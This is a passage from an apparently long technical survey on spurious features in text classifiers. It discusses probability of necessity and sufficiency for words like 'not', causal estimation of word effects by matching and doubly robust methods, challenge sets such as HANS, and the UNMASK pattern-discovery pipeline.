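Joshi and colleagues think that, for many words, knowledge of the task is enough to judge whether PN and PS are high or low. For other words, one can estimate PN with an experiment. They sample texts that contain the feature, hide it, and have a masked language model fill the gap. The model predicts the missing word from the words on both sides, so its suggestions usually fit. They make sure the new word differs from the old one, then have people label the edited text. The estimate of PN is the share of texts whose label changes.

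In a preliminary test on NLI, Joshi and colleagues did this for 20 randomly sampled examples. They used RoBERTa-large to fill the gaps and labelled the results themselves. The estimated PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With 20 examples for each feature, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.92 for negation and from about 0.48 to 0.85 for overlap. The estimates therefore separate punctuation from the other two features but don't show that negation matters more than overlap. They report no estimates of PS.

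There is better evidence for negation. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, took 100 pairs with a negation from each of several corpora and judged whether dropping the negation would change the label. Dropping a word is a slightly different edit from replacing it, but the shares are close to what PN measures:

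| Label of the pair | SNLI: label changes | MNLI: label changes |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 76% | 76% |
| entailment | 62% | 22% |
| neutral | 7% | 17% |

The figures for contradiction agree well with the estimate of 0.8. The other rows show that the PN of "not" means little unless the label is specified. Many negations concern a detail that isn't in the hypothesis. For example, if a man with no shirt on performs with a baton, it follows that he is doing things with a baton, and this would still follow if he wore a shirt.

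The probability of necessity also differs between tasks. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined 263 sentences with negation from film reviews. Removing the negation changed the sentiment in 42% of the cases with words like "not" and "never", and in 23% of those with prefixes or suffixes, such as "un-" or "-less". For example, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" changes from criticism to praise without "not". In a corpus of paired questions, where the task is to recognise paraphrases, fewer than 3% of the negations mattered to the label.

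Sorting texts by whether the negation matters also reveals errors that don't show up in an average. Hossain and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the film reviews, and its F1 score was nearly the same on sentences with negation (0.93) as on those without (0.94). But among the sentences with negation, it scored 0.95 where the negation was unimportant and 0.86 where it was important.

Two errors can affect such an experiment. First, a masked language model may replace "not" with "never", which doesn't change the label because the text still contains a negation. This lowers the estimate for the word "not", and it would make an estimate for negation in general wrong. Second, readers disagree about labels, so some labels will change even if the edit has no effect. Having the same readers label unedited copies shows how often this happens. If their labels differ from the original in 10% of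 the copies, an estimated PN of 0.1 is no evidence of an effect.

The main obstacle is the human labor required. Joshi and colleagues note that a person has to at least review the edited examples. Estimating one PN to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 385 edited texts. Estimating both PN and PS for 100 candidate words would therefore take up to about 77,000 labels, even with one reader per text. PS also takes more work than PN because someone has to decide where to insert the word in each text.

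### When "not" is sufficient for both labels

The definition of spuriousness gives an odd result in the simple model in which a review contains "good" or "bad", and "not" reverses the verdict. Suppose the four possible reviews are equally common. For "not" and the negative label:

| Review | Label | Counts towards | Label after adding or removing "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | positive | PS | negative |
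| "not good" | negative | PN | positive |
| "bad" | negative | neither | positive |
| "not bad" | positive | neither | negative |

Removing "not" from "not good" makes the review positive, so PN is 1. Adding "not" to "good" makes it negative, so PS is also 1. The spuriousness of "not" is therefore 0, the best possible score. But only half of the reviews with "not" are negative, so someone who saw only this word could only guess the label. PN and PS are also both 1 for the positive label, which makes "not" fully sufficient for two mutually exclusive labels.

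The reason is that PS is calculated only from texts that lack the label. In this model, every positive review without "not" contains "good", and "not" guarantees a negative label when "good" is in the text. It fails to do so when the text contains "bad", but a review with "bad" is already negative without "not", so PS excludes it.

Pearl shows that, because of this restriction, adding an independent alternative cause of the effect doesn't change PS. That is useful if the cause only pushes in one direction, whereas "not" can push in either. For example, a dog's face never turns a picture of a dog into a picture without one, so a high PS means that the face is enough to determine the label.

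One of Joshi and colleagues' own experiments has the same problem. They generate sequences of ten symbols and label a sequence 1 if either its first two symbols are identical or it contains the symbol 2, but not both (exclusive or). They use the presence of 2 as an example of a spurious feature with high PN, since removing it reverses the label. But adding a 2 after the first two symbols of a sequence without one also reverses the label, so PS is 1 and the feature is not spurious by their definition.

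Their argument about word overlap suggests what they meant. They inferred that high overlap is insufficient for a label because some pairs with high overlap have another label. By that reasoning, "not bad" would show that "not" is insufficient for the negative label. That is surely right, but PS measures something else. The interventional probability P(Y = y | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ)) is closer to what they meant because it covers every context. For "not" and the negative label, it is 0.5. It can't replace PN, though. If 90% of all reviews are positive, "Titanic" gets a value of 0.9 for the positive label even though it has no effect on the label.

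Pearl had already described a case with this structure, in which a gambler bets on a fair coin toss and wins a dollar if he guesses correctly. If he bet heads and won, tails would have lost, and if he bet tails and lost, heads would have won. So PN and PS of betting heads are both 1, although the chance of winning is one half whichever way he bets. The bet corresponds to "not" and the coin to the adjective. If a bookmaker instead ignored the bet and paid out at random, the frequencies would be the same, but PN and PS would both be zero.

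We can't determine the probability of necessity (PN) or the probability of sufficiency (PS) from average results, even those from a controlled experiment. We have to compare each review with its own edited copy.

This affects automatic methods that work from averages. Wang and Jordan combine PN and PS into the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that a text would have the label with the feature and lack it without. In their method they use a lower bound on this quantity:

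PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ)) − P(Y = y | do(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ))

The bound equals the true PNS only if the feature never changes the label in the opposite direction. For "not" and the negative label, the true PNS is 0.5, because adding "not" changes the label to negative in the half of the contexts that contain "good". The bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so a search for words with a high bound would miss "not". Wang and Jordan also define a version that holds the other features fixed. With the adjective fixed at "good", the bound is 1.

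### Why neutral pairs make a difference

Natural language inference fits the grid better because it has a third label. If a premise describes a person on a horse jumping over an airplane, the hypothesis "A person is training his horse for a competition" is neutral, and it stays neutral when "not" is added. The original pair has neither "not" nor the label "contradiction", so it counts towards PS, and it lowers PS because adding "not" doesn't produce a contradiction. If hypotheses could only be true or false, adding "not" would reverse every label here too, and its PS would again be 1.

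An experiment in the 2020 study by Hossain and colleagues puts a rough limit on PS. They took 500 random pairs each from SNLI and MNLI, added "not" to the main verb of the hypothesis, and labelled the results:

| Corpus | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 21.4% | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| MNLI | 24.0% | 47.6% | 28.4% |

In both corpora, about a third of the original pairs have each label, so about two thirds were not contradictions. If all the contradictions in the table came from those two thirds, PS would be 0.41/0.67 = 0.61 for SNLI and 0.71 for MNLI, ignoring hypotheses that already contained a negation. These values are upper bounds, and the true ones are lower if some of the original contradictions remained contradictions. Neutral pairs are about as common as before, which is consistent with most of them staying neutral, but we can't tell from the totals which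 pairs changed label.

In NLI, "not" is a necessary but insufficient feature, as Joshi and colleagues claim. In sentiment analysis, whether it is sufficient depends on the texts. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) for the negative label is close to 1 in reviews of three or four words, and much lower in long reviews where it reverses only one of many remarks.

### Ignoring some words and combining others

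Joshi and colleagues conclude that a classifier should be invariant to irrelevant spurious words, in the sense of Veitch and colleagues, but should use necessary ones together with their context. They therefore expect balancing the data or erasing a feature from a model to work better for irrelevant words than for necessary ones. They add that most of the features researchers have studied as spurious, including negation and word overlap, are necessary.

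Using a word together with its context is more than giving it the right weight. Suppose a classifier adds up a constant s, a weight a if the review contains "good" and a weight b if it contains "not", and predicts "positive" when the sum is above zero. To get all four reviews right, it needs

- s < 0 for "bad" and s + a + b < 0 for "not good";
- s + a > 0 for "good" and s + b > 0 for "not bad".

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2s + a + b < 0, and adding the other two gives 2s + a + b > 0. No weights satisfy both, so the classifier has to represent the combination of the two words.

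The demand that no single word be informative leads to different advice. It concerns only the share of each label among texts with the word, which can be the same for words that call for opposite treatment:

| Word and corpus | Share with the label | PN | PS | A good classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Titanic", film corpus | 68% positive | 0 | 0 | ignores the word |
| "not", 50% of adjectives are "good" | 50% negative | 1 | 1 | combines it with the adjective |
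| "not", 70% of adjectives are "good" | 70% negative | 1 | 1 | combines it with the adjective |

The first and third corpora fail that requirement and the second meets it, at least for the word "not". But the same classifier is right for the second and third corpora.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two views are connected because the label is uniformly distributed given any feature whose PN and PS are zero. This is true only if the labels are balanced and nothing confounds the feature and the label. It is false for "Titanic" in the film corpus, where the site is a confounder.

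PN and PS don't explain why so many researchers distrust "not" more than "good", since both words have a PN and PS of 1 for both labels in the balanced model. Eisenstein makes a similar point about his grammar of restaurant reviews, where neither the requirement that words be uninformative nor counterfactual invariance justifies treating the negated verb differently from the adjective. He suggests that a reason might come from considering many tasks at once and preferring each word to be directly informative about only a few labels. "Delicious" could then keep its association with positive reviews, while "not", which occurs in texts on every subject, would have to affect the label through the words around it.

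## Estimating the effect of a single word from existing data

Editing reviews and having people relabel them is too expensive for hundreds of candidate words. A cheaper approach uses only the labels a corpus already has. It treats the word as the treatment and the label as the outcome, and compares texts that contain the word with similar texts that lack it, much as an epidemiologist compares patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't.

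### The average effect and its conditions

Let T be 1 if a text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, let X be the rest of the text, and let Y be 1 if the label is positive and 0 otherwise. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

ATE = P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)).

This formula refers to edits that nobody has made. Under three conditions, observed shares can replace them:

ATE = Σ P(x) × [P(Y = 1 | x, T = 1) − P(Y = 1 | x, T = 0)], summed over the values x of X.

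- **No unmeasured confounding.** Apart from the rest of the text, nothing influences both the word and the label.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of context occurs both with and without the word, so 0 < P(T = 1 | x) < 1 for every x.
- **A well-defined change.** It is clear what the text looks like with and without the word. Deleting "love", replacing it with "like" and replacing it with "hate" are three treatments with three effects.

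The earlier corpus of 1,000 reviews has 630 that read "good", 70 "not good", 180 "bad" and 120 "not bad". The rest of the text is "good" in 70% of the reviews and "bad" in 30%, so the effect of "not" is 0.7 × (0 − 1) + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = −0.4. This matches the earlier figure of −40 percentage points, while the raw difference was −15 points.

The average also depends on which texts it covers. Among the 190 reviews that contain "not", the word makes 70 negative and 120 positive, so its average effect on them is (120 − 70)/190, or +26 points. Methods that find a match for each text containing the word estimate this average, called the average effect on the treated. For "not", it has the opposite sign from the average over all reviews. PN and PS count changes in one direction at a time, so opposite changes don't cancel.

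Whether there is unmeasured confounding depends on who supplied the labels. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) argue in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that the text captures all the confounding if annotators receive texts at random, and they give MNLI as an example. This holds when readers assign the labels, but in MNLI's training data crowdworkers were given the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it. Star ratings also fail the condition. If fame influences both the word "Titanic" and the rating, and the other words don't reveal it, adjusting for those words leaves an association of 18 points even though the true effect is zero.

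### Why overlap nearly fails in text

The rest of a text often makes a word almost certain or almost impossible. "Spielberg" is very likely after "a film by Steven" and practically impossible in most other places. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) gives the example of "kill", which has almost no chance of occurring in a comment about a happy event.

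Long texts, such as film reviews that may have hundreds of words, make this worse because the evidence from many words multiplies. Suppose a word occurs in half of all texts, and the other words are independent of each other once we know whether it occurs. If a text contains ten other words that are each half as common in texts with the first word as in texts without it, the odds that the text contains the first word are 1 to 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

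The propensity score is the probability e(x) = P(T = 1 | x). We can also write the average effect as a weighted average of the labels, (1/n) Σ αᵢYᵢ, where the weight α is 1/e(x) for a text with the word and −1/(1 − e(x)) for a text without it. Rare combinations therefore get large weights. In the corpus above, "not" occurs in 10% of the reviews with "good", so each "not good" has a weight of 10. If only 7 of those 700 reviews contained "not", each would have a weight of 100, and one labelling error among them would move the estimate by 10 points. If none did, the data would contain no information about "not good", and any estimate would depend on extrapolation by a model.

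Describing the context more crudely improves the overlap but brings the confounding back. If X recorded only the number of commas, say, there would be plenty of reviews with and without "not" for each value, but the estimate would stay near −15. Lin and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting the label, and ν² is the average squared weight. The researcher chooses C_Y and C_D as guesses at how much the omitted parts of the text would add to predicting the label and to the weights. A richer description of the text lowers σ but usually raises ν. For "not", ν is 3.0 in the original corpus and 8.5 if only 7 reviews contain "not good". With everything else equal, leaving out the same information could bias the estimate almost three times as much.

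### Matching texts that were equally likely to contain the word

Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, applied propensity-score matching to every word in a vocabulary. For each word, his method

1. trains a logistic regression to predict from a review's other words whether it contains this one;
2. pairs each review that contains the word with an unused review that lacks it and has a similar propensity score;
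3. tests whether the labels differ between the two groups.

Matching on the propensity score alone is enough in principle, because reviews with the same score have the same distribution of other words whether or not they contain the word. This assumes that the regression is correct and that the other words capture all the confounding.

Poor matches can undo the adjustment completely, as the film corpus from two sites shows. "Titanic" occurs in 400 of the fans' 500 reviews and 100 of the critics' 500, and has no effect on the label. Suppose the other words reveal the site, so that the propensity score is 0.8 for fans and 0.2 for critics:

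| Matching rule | Pairs | Positive with "Titanic" | Positive without | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match every review, use each match once | 500 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Same score only, use each match once | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Same score only, reuse matches | 500 | 68% | 68% | 0 |

There are only 100 fan reviews without "Titanic" to match with the 400 that have it. If every review must have its own match, 300 fan reviews are paired with critics' reviews, and the estimate equals the raw association. Limiting the difference in scores prevents these pairings but discards 300 reviews. Reusing matches keeps them, but each of the 100 fan reviews without the word counts four times.

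Paul's example from real data is "said" in reviews of doctors. It correlates more strongly with negative reviews than "horrible" does, because people use it when they complain about receptionists and records. He prints four matched pairs:

| Score, with "said" | Label | Score, without "said" | Label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.804 | negative | 0.788 | negative | 0 |
| 0.632 | negative | 0.505 | positive | −1 |
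| 0.201 | positive | 0.196 | negative | +1 |
| 0.060 | negative | 0.060 | negative | 0 |

In the second pair, the review with "said" describes a wait of over two hours, and its match praises a helpful receptionist and a wait of about ten minutes. Deleting "said" would not turn the complaint into praise, so the −1 comes entirely from a poor match. The third pair has nearly equal scores, but one review is about a friendly doctor and the other is about a week of wasted trips to the pharmacy. Equal scores make the two groups similar on average, but the reviews within a pair can still differ, and in this example the resulting errors happen to cancel.

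Paul's formula for McNemar's test uses the wrong counts. The test compares the number of pairs whose labels differ in each direction, which gives (1 − 1)²/(1 + 1) = 0 for these four pairs. The printed formula instead uses the total number of negative reviews with the word, 3, and of positive reviews without it, 1, which gives (3 − 1)²/(3 + 1) = 1. It would give zero for the strongest possible effect, where every review with the word is negative and every match is positive. The formula also favours positive words. When half the matches are positive, a word whose reviews are 95% positive scores 2.6 times as high as one whose reviews are 95% negative. Paul reports that the top words for films were mostly positive, so the experiments may have used the formula as printed.

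He had no true effects to compare his estimates with, so he judged the method by the F1 scores of sentiment classifiers that used only the top-ranked words. Compared with ranking by a chi-squared test, matching raised the average score by 0.021 when classifiers were tested on the kind of reviews they were trained on, and by 0.053 when they were tested on another kind, for example trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews. One would hope for this pattern, but most of the second gain came from the classifier trained on film reviews. Matching also lowered "said" only from fifth place to tenth in the word ranking.

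An F1 score is also a poor guide to the quality of a causal estimate. Bad matching in the film corpus gives "Titanic" a large estimated effect, which helps a classifier as long as the fans keep giving high ratings. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, studied a related problem, in which text stands in for an unrecorded confounder. Using synthetic texts with a known true effect, they found that a more accurate text classifier did not necessarily give a better causal estimate.

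*Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (Shan, Foulds and Pan, 2020) replaces the propensity score with a short description of each text, such as its mix of topics, and matches texts with similar descriptions. Two reviews about waiting times are then more likely to form a pair. The method assumes that the description retains whatever confounds the word and the label, but a mix of topics may well omit the reviewer's mood.

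### Matching the words on either side

Wang and Culotta match sentences by the immediate context of the word. They take up to five words on each side, represent them by BERT's internal activations, and find the most similar context in a sentence without the word. With labels of 1 and −1, the estimated effect is the average of y − y*, where y is the label of the sentence and y* that of its match. Two of their pairs are:

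| Context with the word | Matched context | y − y* |
|---|---|---|
| "it's refreshing to see a movie that" (positive) | the same phrase with "rare" in place of "refreshing" (negative) | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" (positive) | a similar phrase ending in "direction of kevin" (positive) | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The second pair correctly suggests that "Spielberg" has no effect. Wang and Culotta take the first pair as evidence that "refreshing" makes a sentence positive. But each label applies to a whole sentence, and both sentences here continue after "that". "It's rare to see a movie that" can introduce praise as easily as criticism, so the negative label probably comes from words outside the matched context. If the original sentence would have stayed positive with "rare" in place of "refreshing", the correct difference for this pair is 0, not 2. One such error in ten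 pairs raises the estimate by 0.2. Such errors cancel only if they are equally common in both directions, which is unlikely for a word that mostly occurs in positive sentences.

Because good matches are often missing, Wang and Culotta don't rely on the estimated effect alone. They use it as one input to a second classifier, which labels words as genuine or spurious. Other inputs are

- the average and maximum similarity of the matches, and how much it varies;
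- the effect estimated from the five closest matches only, and an average that gives closer matches more weight;
- the similarity of the closest positive and closest negative sentence;
- the word's weight in an ordinary sentiment or toxicity classifier;
- differences between the activations for the original and matched contexts.

They trained this word classifier, a logistic regression, on words that people had marked as genuine or spurious. All of these words were strongly correlated with a label. The AUC in the table is the probability that the classifier ranks a random genuine word above a random spurious one, so guessing gives 0.5:

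| Corpus | Sentences or tweets | Genuine / spurious words | AUC | AUC when trained on the other corpus for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,662 | 174 / 90 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 20,232 | 100 / 119 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 15,216 | 73 / 40 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 6,774 | 45 / 72 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

This is good enough to shorten a list for someone to check, but not to replace that person. The ground truth is human judgement about the words, on which two annotators agreed 96% of the time, not the measured effect of any word. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches also had a larger weight in the word classifier (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8). The classifier has therefore partly learned what kinds of words have close matches, which helps to sort words but doesn't measure their effects.

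### Correcting a model's errors instead of pairing texts

The most obvious way to use a trained model g is to average its change in prediction, g(X, 1) − g(X, 0), over all texts. But that is the word's effect on the prediction. If g has learned a spurious correlation, the estimate includes it. A doubly robust estimator adds a correction based on the model's errors:

ATE = average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + average of [α × (Y − g(X, T))]

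Suppose g ignores "not" and predicts only from the adjective, giving "good" a probability of 0.9 and "bad" 0.4. The first term is then zero, and the correction has to do all the work:

| Phrase | Reviews | Y − g | α | Reviews × α × (Y − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 70 | −0.9 | 10 | −630 |
| "good" | 630 | 0.1 | −1.11 | −70 |
| "not bad" | 120 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 180 |
| "bad" | 180 | −0.4 | −1.67 | 120 |

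The total is −400. Dividing by 1,000 reviews gives −0.4, which is the correct effect even though the model omits the word "not". The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct if either g or the weights are correct.

The weights still cause trouble when the propensity score is close to 0 or 1, because a small error in a tiny probability becomes a huge error in its inverse. Bansal and Sharma therefore train a network to output α directly, by minimising the average of

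α(X, T)² − 2 × [α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)].

α is called the Riesz representer, after the theorem that guarantees it exists. For a context with propensity e, the minimum is at α = 1/e when the word is present and −1/(1 − e) when it is absent, so the ideal weights are the same as before. The method avoids dividing by an estimated probability, but it can't supply comparisons that the corpus lacks.

In practice, the network works roughly as intended. In a corpus where "kill" is strongly associated with violent language, comments containing "kill" and other violent words got weights of about 1.8, while comments with "kill" in a milder context got weights of about 6.

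Bansal and Sharma checked their estimator against known effects. They put an artificial word in front of online comments, chose it according to a property of the text, and generated new toxicity labels on which it had a fixed effect. The word followed the property in all but 1%, 5% or 10% of the comments. With a true effect of 50 points and BERT as the language model, the average errors in points were:

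| Comments that break the link | Model's own effect | Propensity weights | Riesz weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

This is the most relevant test of the methods for single words because the artificial word is confounded with the rest of the text. The Riesz weights did clearly better, though their error at 1% was still 15.6 points with DistilBERT, the smaller model. The effect of a natural word is harder to estimate because the word's occurrence depends on many properties of the text rather than a single binary one.

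### Training a classifier towards the estimated effect

Bansal and Sharma want the estimate τ so that they can control a classifier f. For each suspect word, they propose adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ × (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

If τ is zero, this penalty trains the classifier to ignore the word. If τ is not zero, the penalty pushes the classifier toward the same change in every text, which is wrong for a word like "not". Adding "not" changes a perfect classifier's prediction by −1 in reviews with "good" and by +1 in reviews with "bad". If these make up 70% and 30% of reviews, τ is −0.4 and the perfect classifier's average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84, while a classifier that lowers the probability by 0.4 in every review has no penalty.

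Their reported results come from a variant that adds edited copies of the training texts and randomly changes just enough labels to produce the average effect. This variant has the same weakness, since the average doesn't indicate which labels to change.

In one experiment, Bansal and Sharma used film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". An ordinary BERT classifier gave a high rating an effect of 72 points, while the Riesz estimate was 53. Training towards the Riesz estimate raised accuracy only from 89.0% to 89.4%. It raised the average accuracy over the four combinations of rating and label from 56% to 63%, but setting the effect to zero raised that average to 68%, with the same overall accuracy. The meaning of the 53 points is also unclear, because the label comes from the reviewer's own star rating, and writing "8/10" in the text can't change that rating. They acknowledge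 that their causal graph may be wrong for these reviews.

They also suggest using the estimates to find bias among annotators. In a corpus of online comments, "gay" had an estimated effect of 22 points on the toxicity label, compared with 15 for "racist" and 0 for "guys". Annotators may have treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity, or the word may often occur in hostile comments and the adjustment may have missed part of that hostility. Having people relabel the comments with the word replaced would distinguish these explanations.

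### The effect of "love"

Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent: Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, applied the same kind of estimator to the word "love" in IMDB reviews. RieszNet is a network with a shared text encoder and separate outputs for the label and the weights. They estimated an effect of 2.9 points, compared with a raw association of 18.4. The estimate ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 as they varied the strength of one penalty.

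A small effect is plausible because "love" seldom expresses an opinion of the film in a sample of reviews that Frees and Pollack print. It appears in "falls in love", in the title *Love Actually*, and inside "beloved" and "thriller-lover". These examples also show that the treatment is badly defined. Frees and Pollack create a text with the word by putting "love" at the front of the review, which is not how people use it.

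The number 2.9 itself has little support. They tested the method by inserting an artificial word, such as "asparagus", into a random half of the reviews and changing labels until the word had a chosen effect:

| True effect (points) | Estimate, both outputs trained together | Estimate, outputs trained in turn |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −47.4 | −38.7 |
| −25 | −27.4 | −31.9 |
| 25 | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 37.5 |

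They used the version in the last column for "love" because its results were more stable. Its average error was between 5 and 13 points, which is more than the estimate for "love", though these tests used only 500 reviews. The results also depended heavily on the network's design. When the output layer for the label was more complex and both outputs were trained together, the estimate for a true effect of 50 points was 3 points.

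This test cannot show that the method removes confounding, because the artificial word is independent of the rest of the review. Comparing the labels of reviews with and without the word already gives the right answer. Frees and Pollack's errors were smaller relative to the true effect than Bansal and Sharma's with DistilBERT and 1% overlap, but Frees and Pollack had an easier problem. They also state that the overlap condition fails for real IMDB reviews. Anyone who wants to estimate the effect of "love" would learn more by having readers label a few hundred edited reviews.

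### Isolating one attribute and generating the comparison texts

Researchers often care more about an attribute such as humour or politeness than about a single word. Lin and colleagues distinguish two effects of such an attribute. The natural effect includes the effects of whatever usually occurs with the attribute, so the natural effect of humour in film scripts includes some of the effect of optimism. The isolated effect is the difference in outcome between texts with and without humour when the rest of the language has the same distribution in both groups. The isolated effect is the relevant one for a classifier that should respond to a feature itself and not to what usually occurs with it.

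One study estimates a word's effect with a doubly robust formula and tests the method on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes. The votes depended on ten categories of words in a known way, so the true effects were known. Adjusting for more of the other nine categories moved the estimates closer to the true effect. This confirms that the estimator works when the researcher can measure every relevant part of the text, which is the condition most in doubt in practice.

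The second test compared estimates from Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs with the result of a clinical trial. All the 95% confidence intervals contained the trial's result, but they also contained zero. The treatment was the drug the writer took, not the wording of the post, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of words.

Researchers can avoid searching for similar texts by having a language model write them. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), Imai and Nakamura have a generative model produce or reproduce the texts, then use its internal representation of them to estimate the effect. Because they know exactly which representation produced each text, they don't have to approximate it with a separate model.

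Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, go further by changing a language model's internal representation as it writes. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations down into many features that people can often interpret. They then strengthen one feature, such as one related to civility in comments at council meetings. They plan to show the resulting texts to randomly chosen readers and compare their reactions.

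Random assignment removes confounding by the readers, but strengthening a feature usually changes other things about the text. One can adjust for these using an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole text, but a good embedding also encodes the feature itself, so it predicts the treatment perfectly and leaves no overlap. Feldman and colleagues measure how strongly each text expresses the feature, remove from the embedding whatever this measurement predicts, and adjust for the remainder. In simulations with known effects, this gave much better estimates than adjusting for the full embedding.

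The remedy assumes that the part it removes contains only the feature of interest. If stronger civility always makes comments longer, the remedy also removes the part of length that rises with civility, so the estimate still includes the effect of that extra length. An advantage of editing a single word by hand is that a reader can see exactly what else has changed.

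## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on a word

An estimate of a word's effect on the label indicates how a classifier should treat the word. To find out how a trained classifier actually treats it, one can edit texts and run the model again. The right test depends on the word, because replacing "Titanic" with another title should not change a sentiment prediction, but deleting "not" usually should.

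### Changing an irrelevant word

For a word that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, researchers can change only that word and check that the prediction stays the same. Joshi and colleagues mention replacing a name with another name of the same type. Eshuijs and colleagues used this kind of test with actors' names in film reviews.

Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it, because a deletion can leave an ungrammatical sentence and the model may react to that. But if we replace a film title with "Ip Man", and "Ip Man" is also associated with one label in the training data, the test measures the difference between the two titles' effects, so it is worth trying several replacements.

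Counting only changed labels can miss much of a classifier's reliance on a word. Suppose a classifier has learned from the film corpus that "Titanic" multiplies the odds of a positive review by 0.68/0.32, or 2.1, and that its absence multiplies them by 0.47. If the other words of a review put the probability of a positive label at 90%, replacing the title lowers the classifier's probability from 95% to 81%, and the predicted label is still "positive". The label changes only when the other words alone give a probability between 32% and 68%. A test on clear-cut reviews would therefore find no changed labels, so it should also record the probabilities.

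### Keeping a necessary word and changing the rest

With "not", the same edit can't expose the usual fault. Compare a correct classifier with one that predicts "negative" whenever "not" appears and otherwise goes by the adjective:

| Phrase | Correct classifier | Shortcut classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | positive | positive |
| "not good" | negative | negative |
| "bad" | negative | negative |
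| "not bad" | positive | negative |

Deleting "not" from "not good" changes both classifiers' predictions to "positive", so it doesn't distinguish them. Changing "not good" to "not bad" does, because only the correct classifier's prediction changes. An ordinary test set may not reveal much either. In the earlier corpus of 1,000 reviews, the shortcut classifier is wrong only on the 120 that read "not bad", so its accuracy is 88%.

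For a necessary word, one tests whether the word alone is enough to produce the prediction. Joshi and colleagues describe doing this with two sets of texts that share the feature but have different labels. HANS is a test of this kind for word overlap.

### Why two challenge sets disagree about word overlap

Changing the label while keeping the word requires changing something else, and the model has to handle that change correctly too. Joshi and colleagues trained two models on MNLI and tested their reliance on word overlap with HANS and with pairs from MNLI's development data in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

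| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI pairs, entailment | MNLI pairs, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to depend heavily on overlap on HANS, where its score of 56.2% is below the 67% that random answers would get. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains that models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment. On the pairs from MNLI, the same model hardly seems to have a problem.

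Joshi and colleagues attribute models' errors on HANS to constructions in its non-entailment pairs that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or a sentence like "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model that has never learned how "probably" changes a statement will predict that this sentence entails "The artists saw the authors", even if the model does not rely on word overlap.

Ravuru and Srivastava's results for a smaller RoBERTa fit this explanation. The model scored 81%, 30% and 41% on the three kinds of non-entailment pair in HANS. A model that predicted entailment whenever overlap was high would do badly on all three.

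That doesn't make 93.6% the true figure. A hypothesis that repeats the premise with "not" added has high overlap, but a model can label it a contradiction because of the "not", which is another shortcut. I expect such pairs to be common among high-overlap contradictions in MNLI.

A useful control would be sentence pairs with the same constructions but little word overlap. If a model also predicts that "Probably the artists saw the authors" entails "The painters noticed the writers", the error comes from how it handles "probably".

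### UNMASK, step by step

These tests require someone to choose the word or pattern first. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates the choice as well as the test. On MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. The rule for negation, for instance, checks whether the hypothesis contains one of 21 words such as "not", "never" and "didn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for faulty rules, and GPT-4o rewrites them. After removing duplicates, UNMASK had 172 rules left from 625 proposals.
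2. Fisher's exact test checks on 70% of the examples whether a pattern and a label occur together more often than chance would explain. The procedure holds the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, which is less strict than the correction Gardner and colleagues used with their z-test. But a pattern also has to pass again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. UNMASK keeps the ten best by a score that combines odds ratio, frequency and precision.
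3. A reliance screen takes the examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually goes with. It checks whether the model wrongly predicts the usual label more often there than when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o edits examples so that the rule returns false and the correct label stays the same. The program runs the rule to confirm the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the intended label. GPT-4o can revise a rejected edit up to three times.
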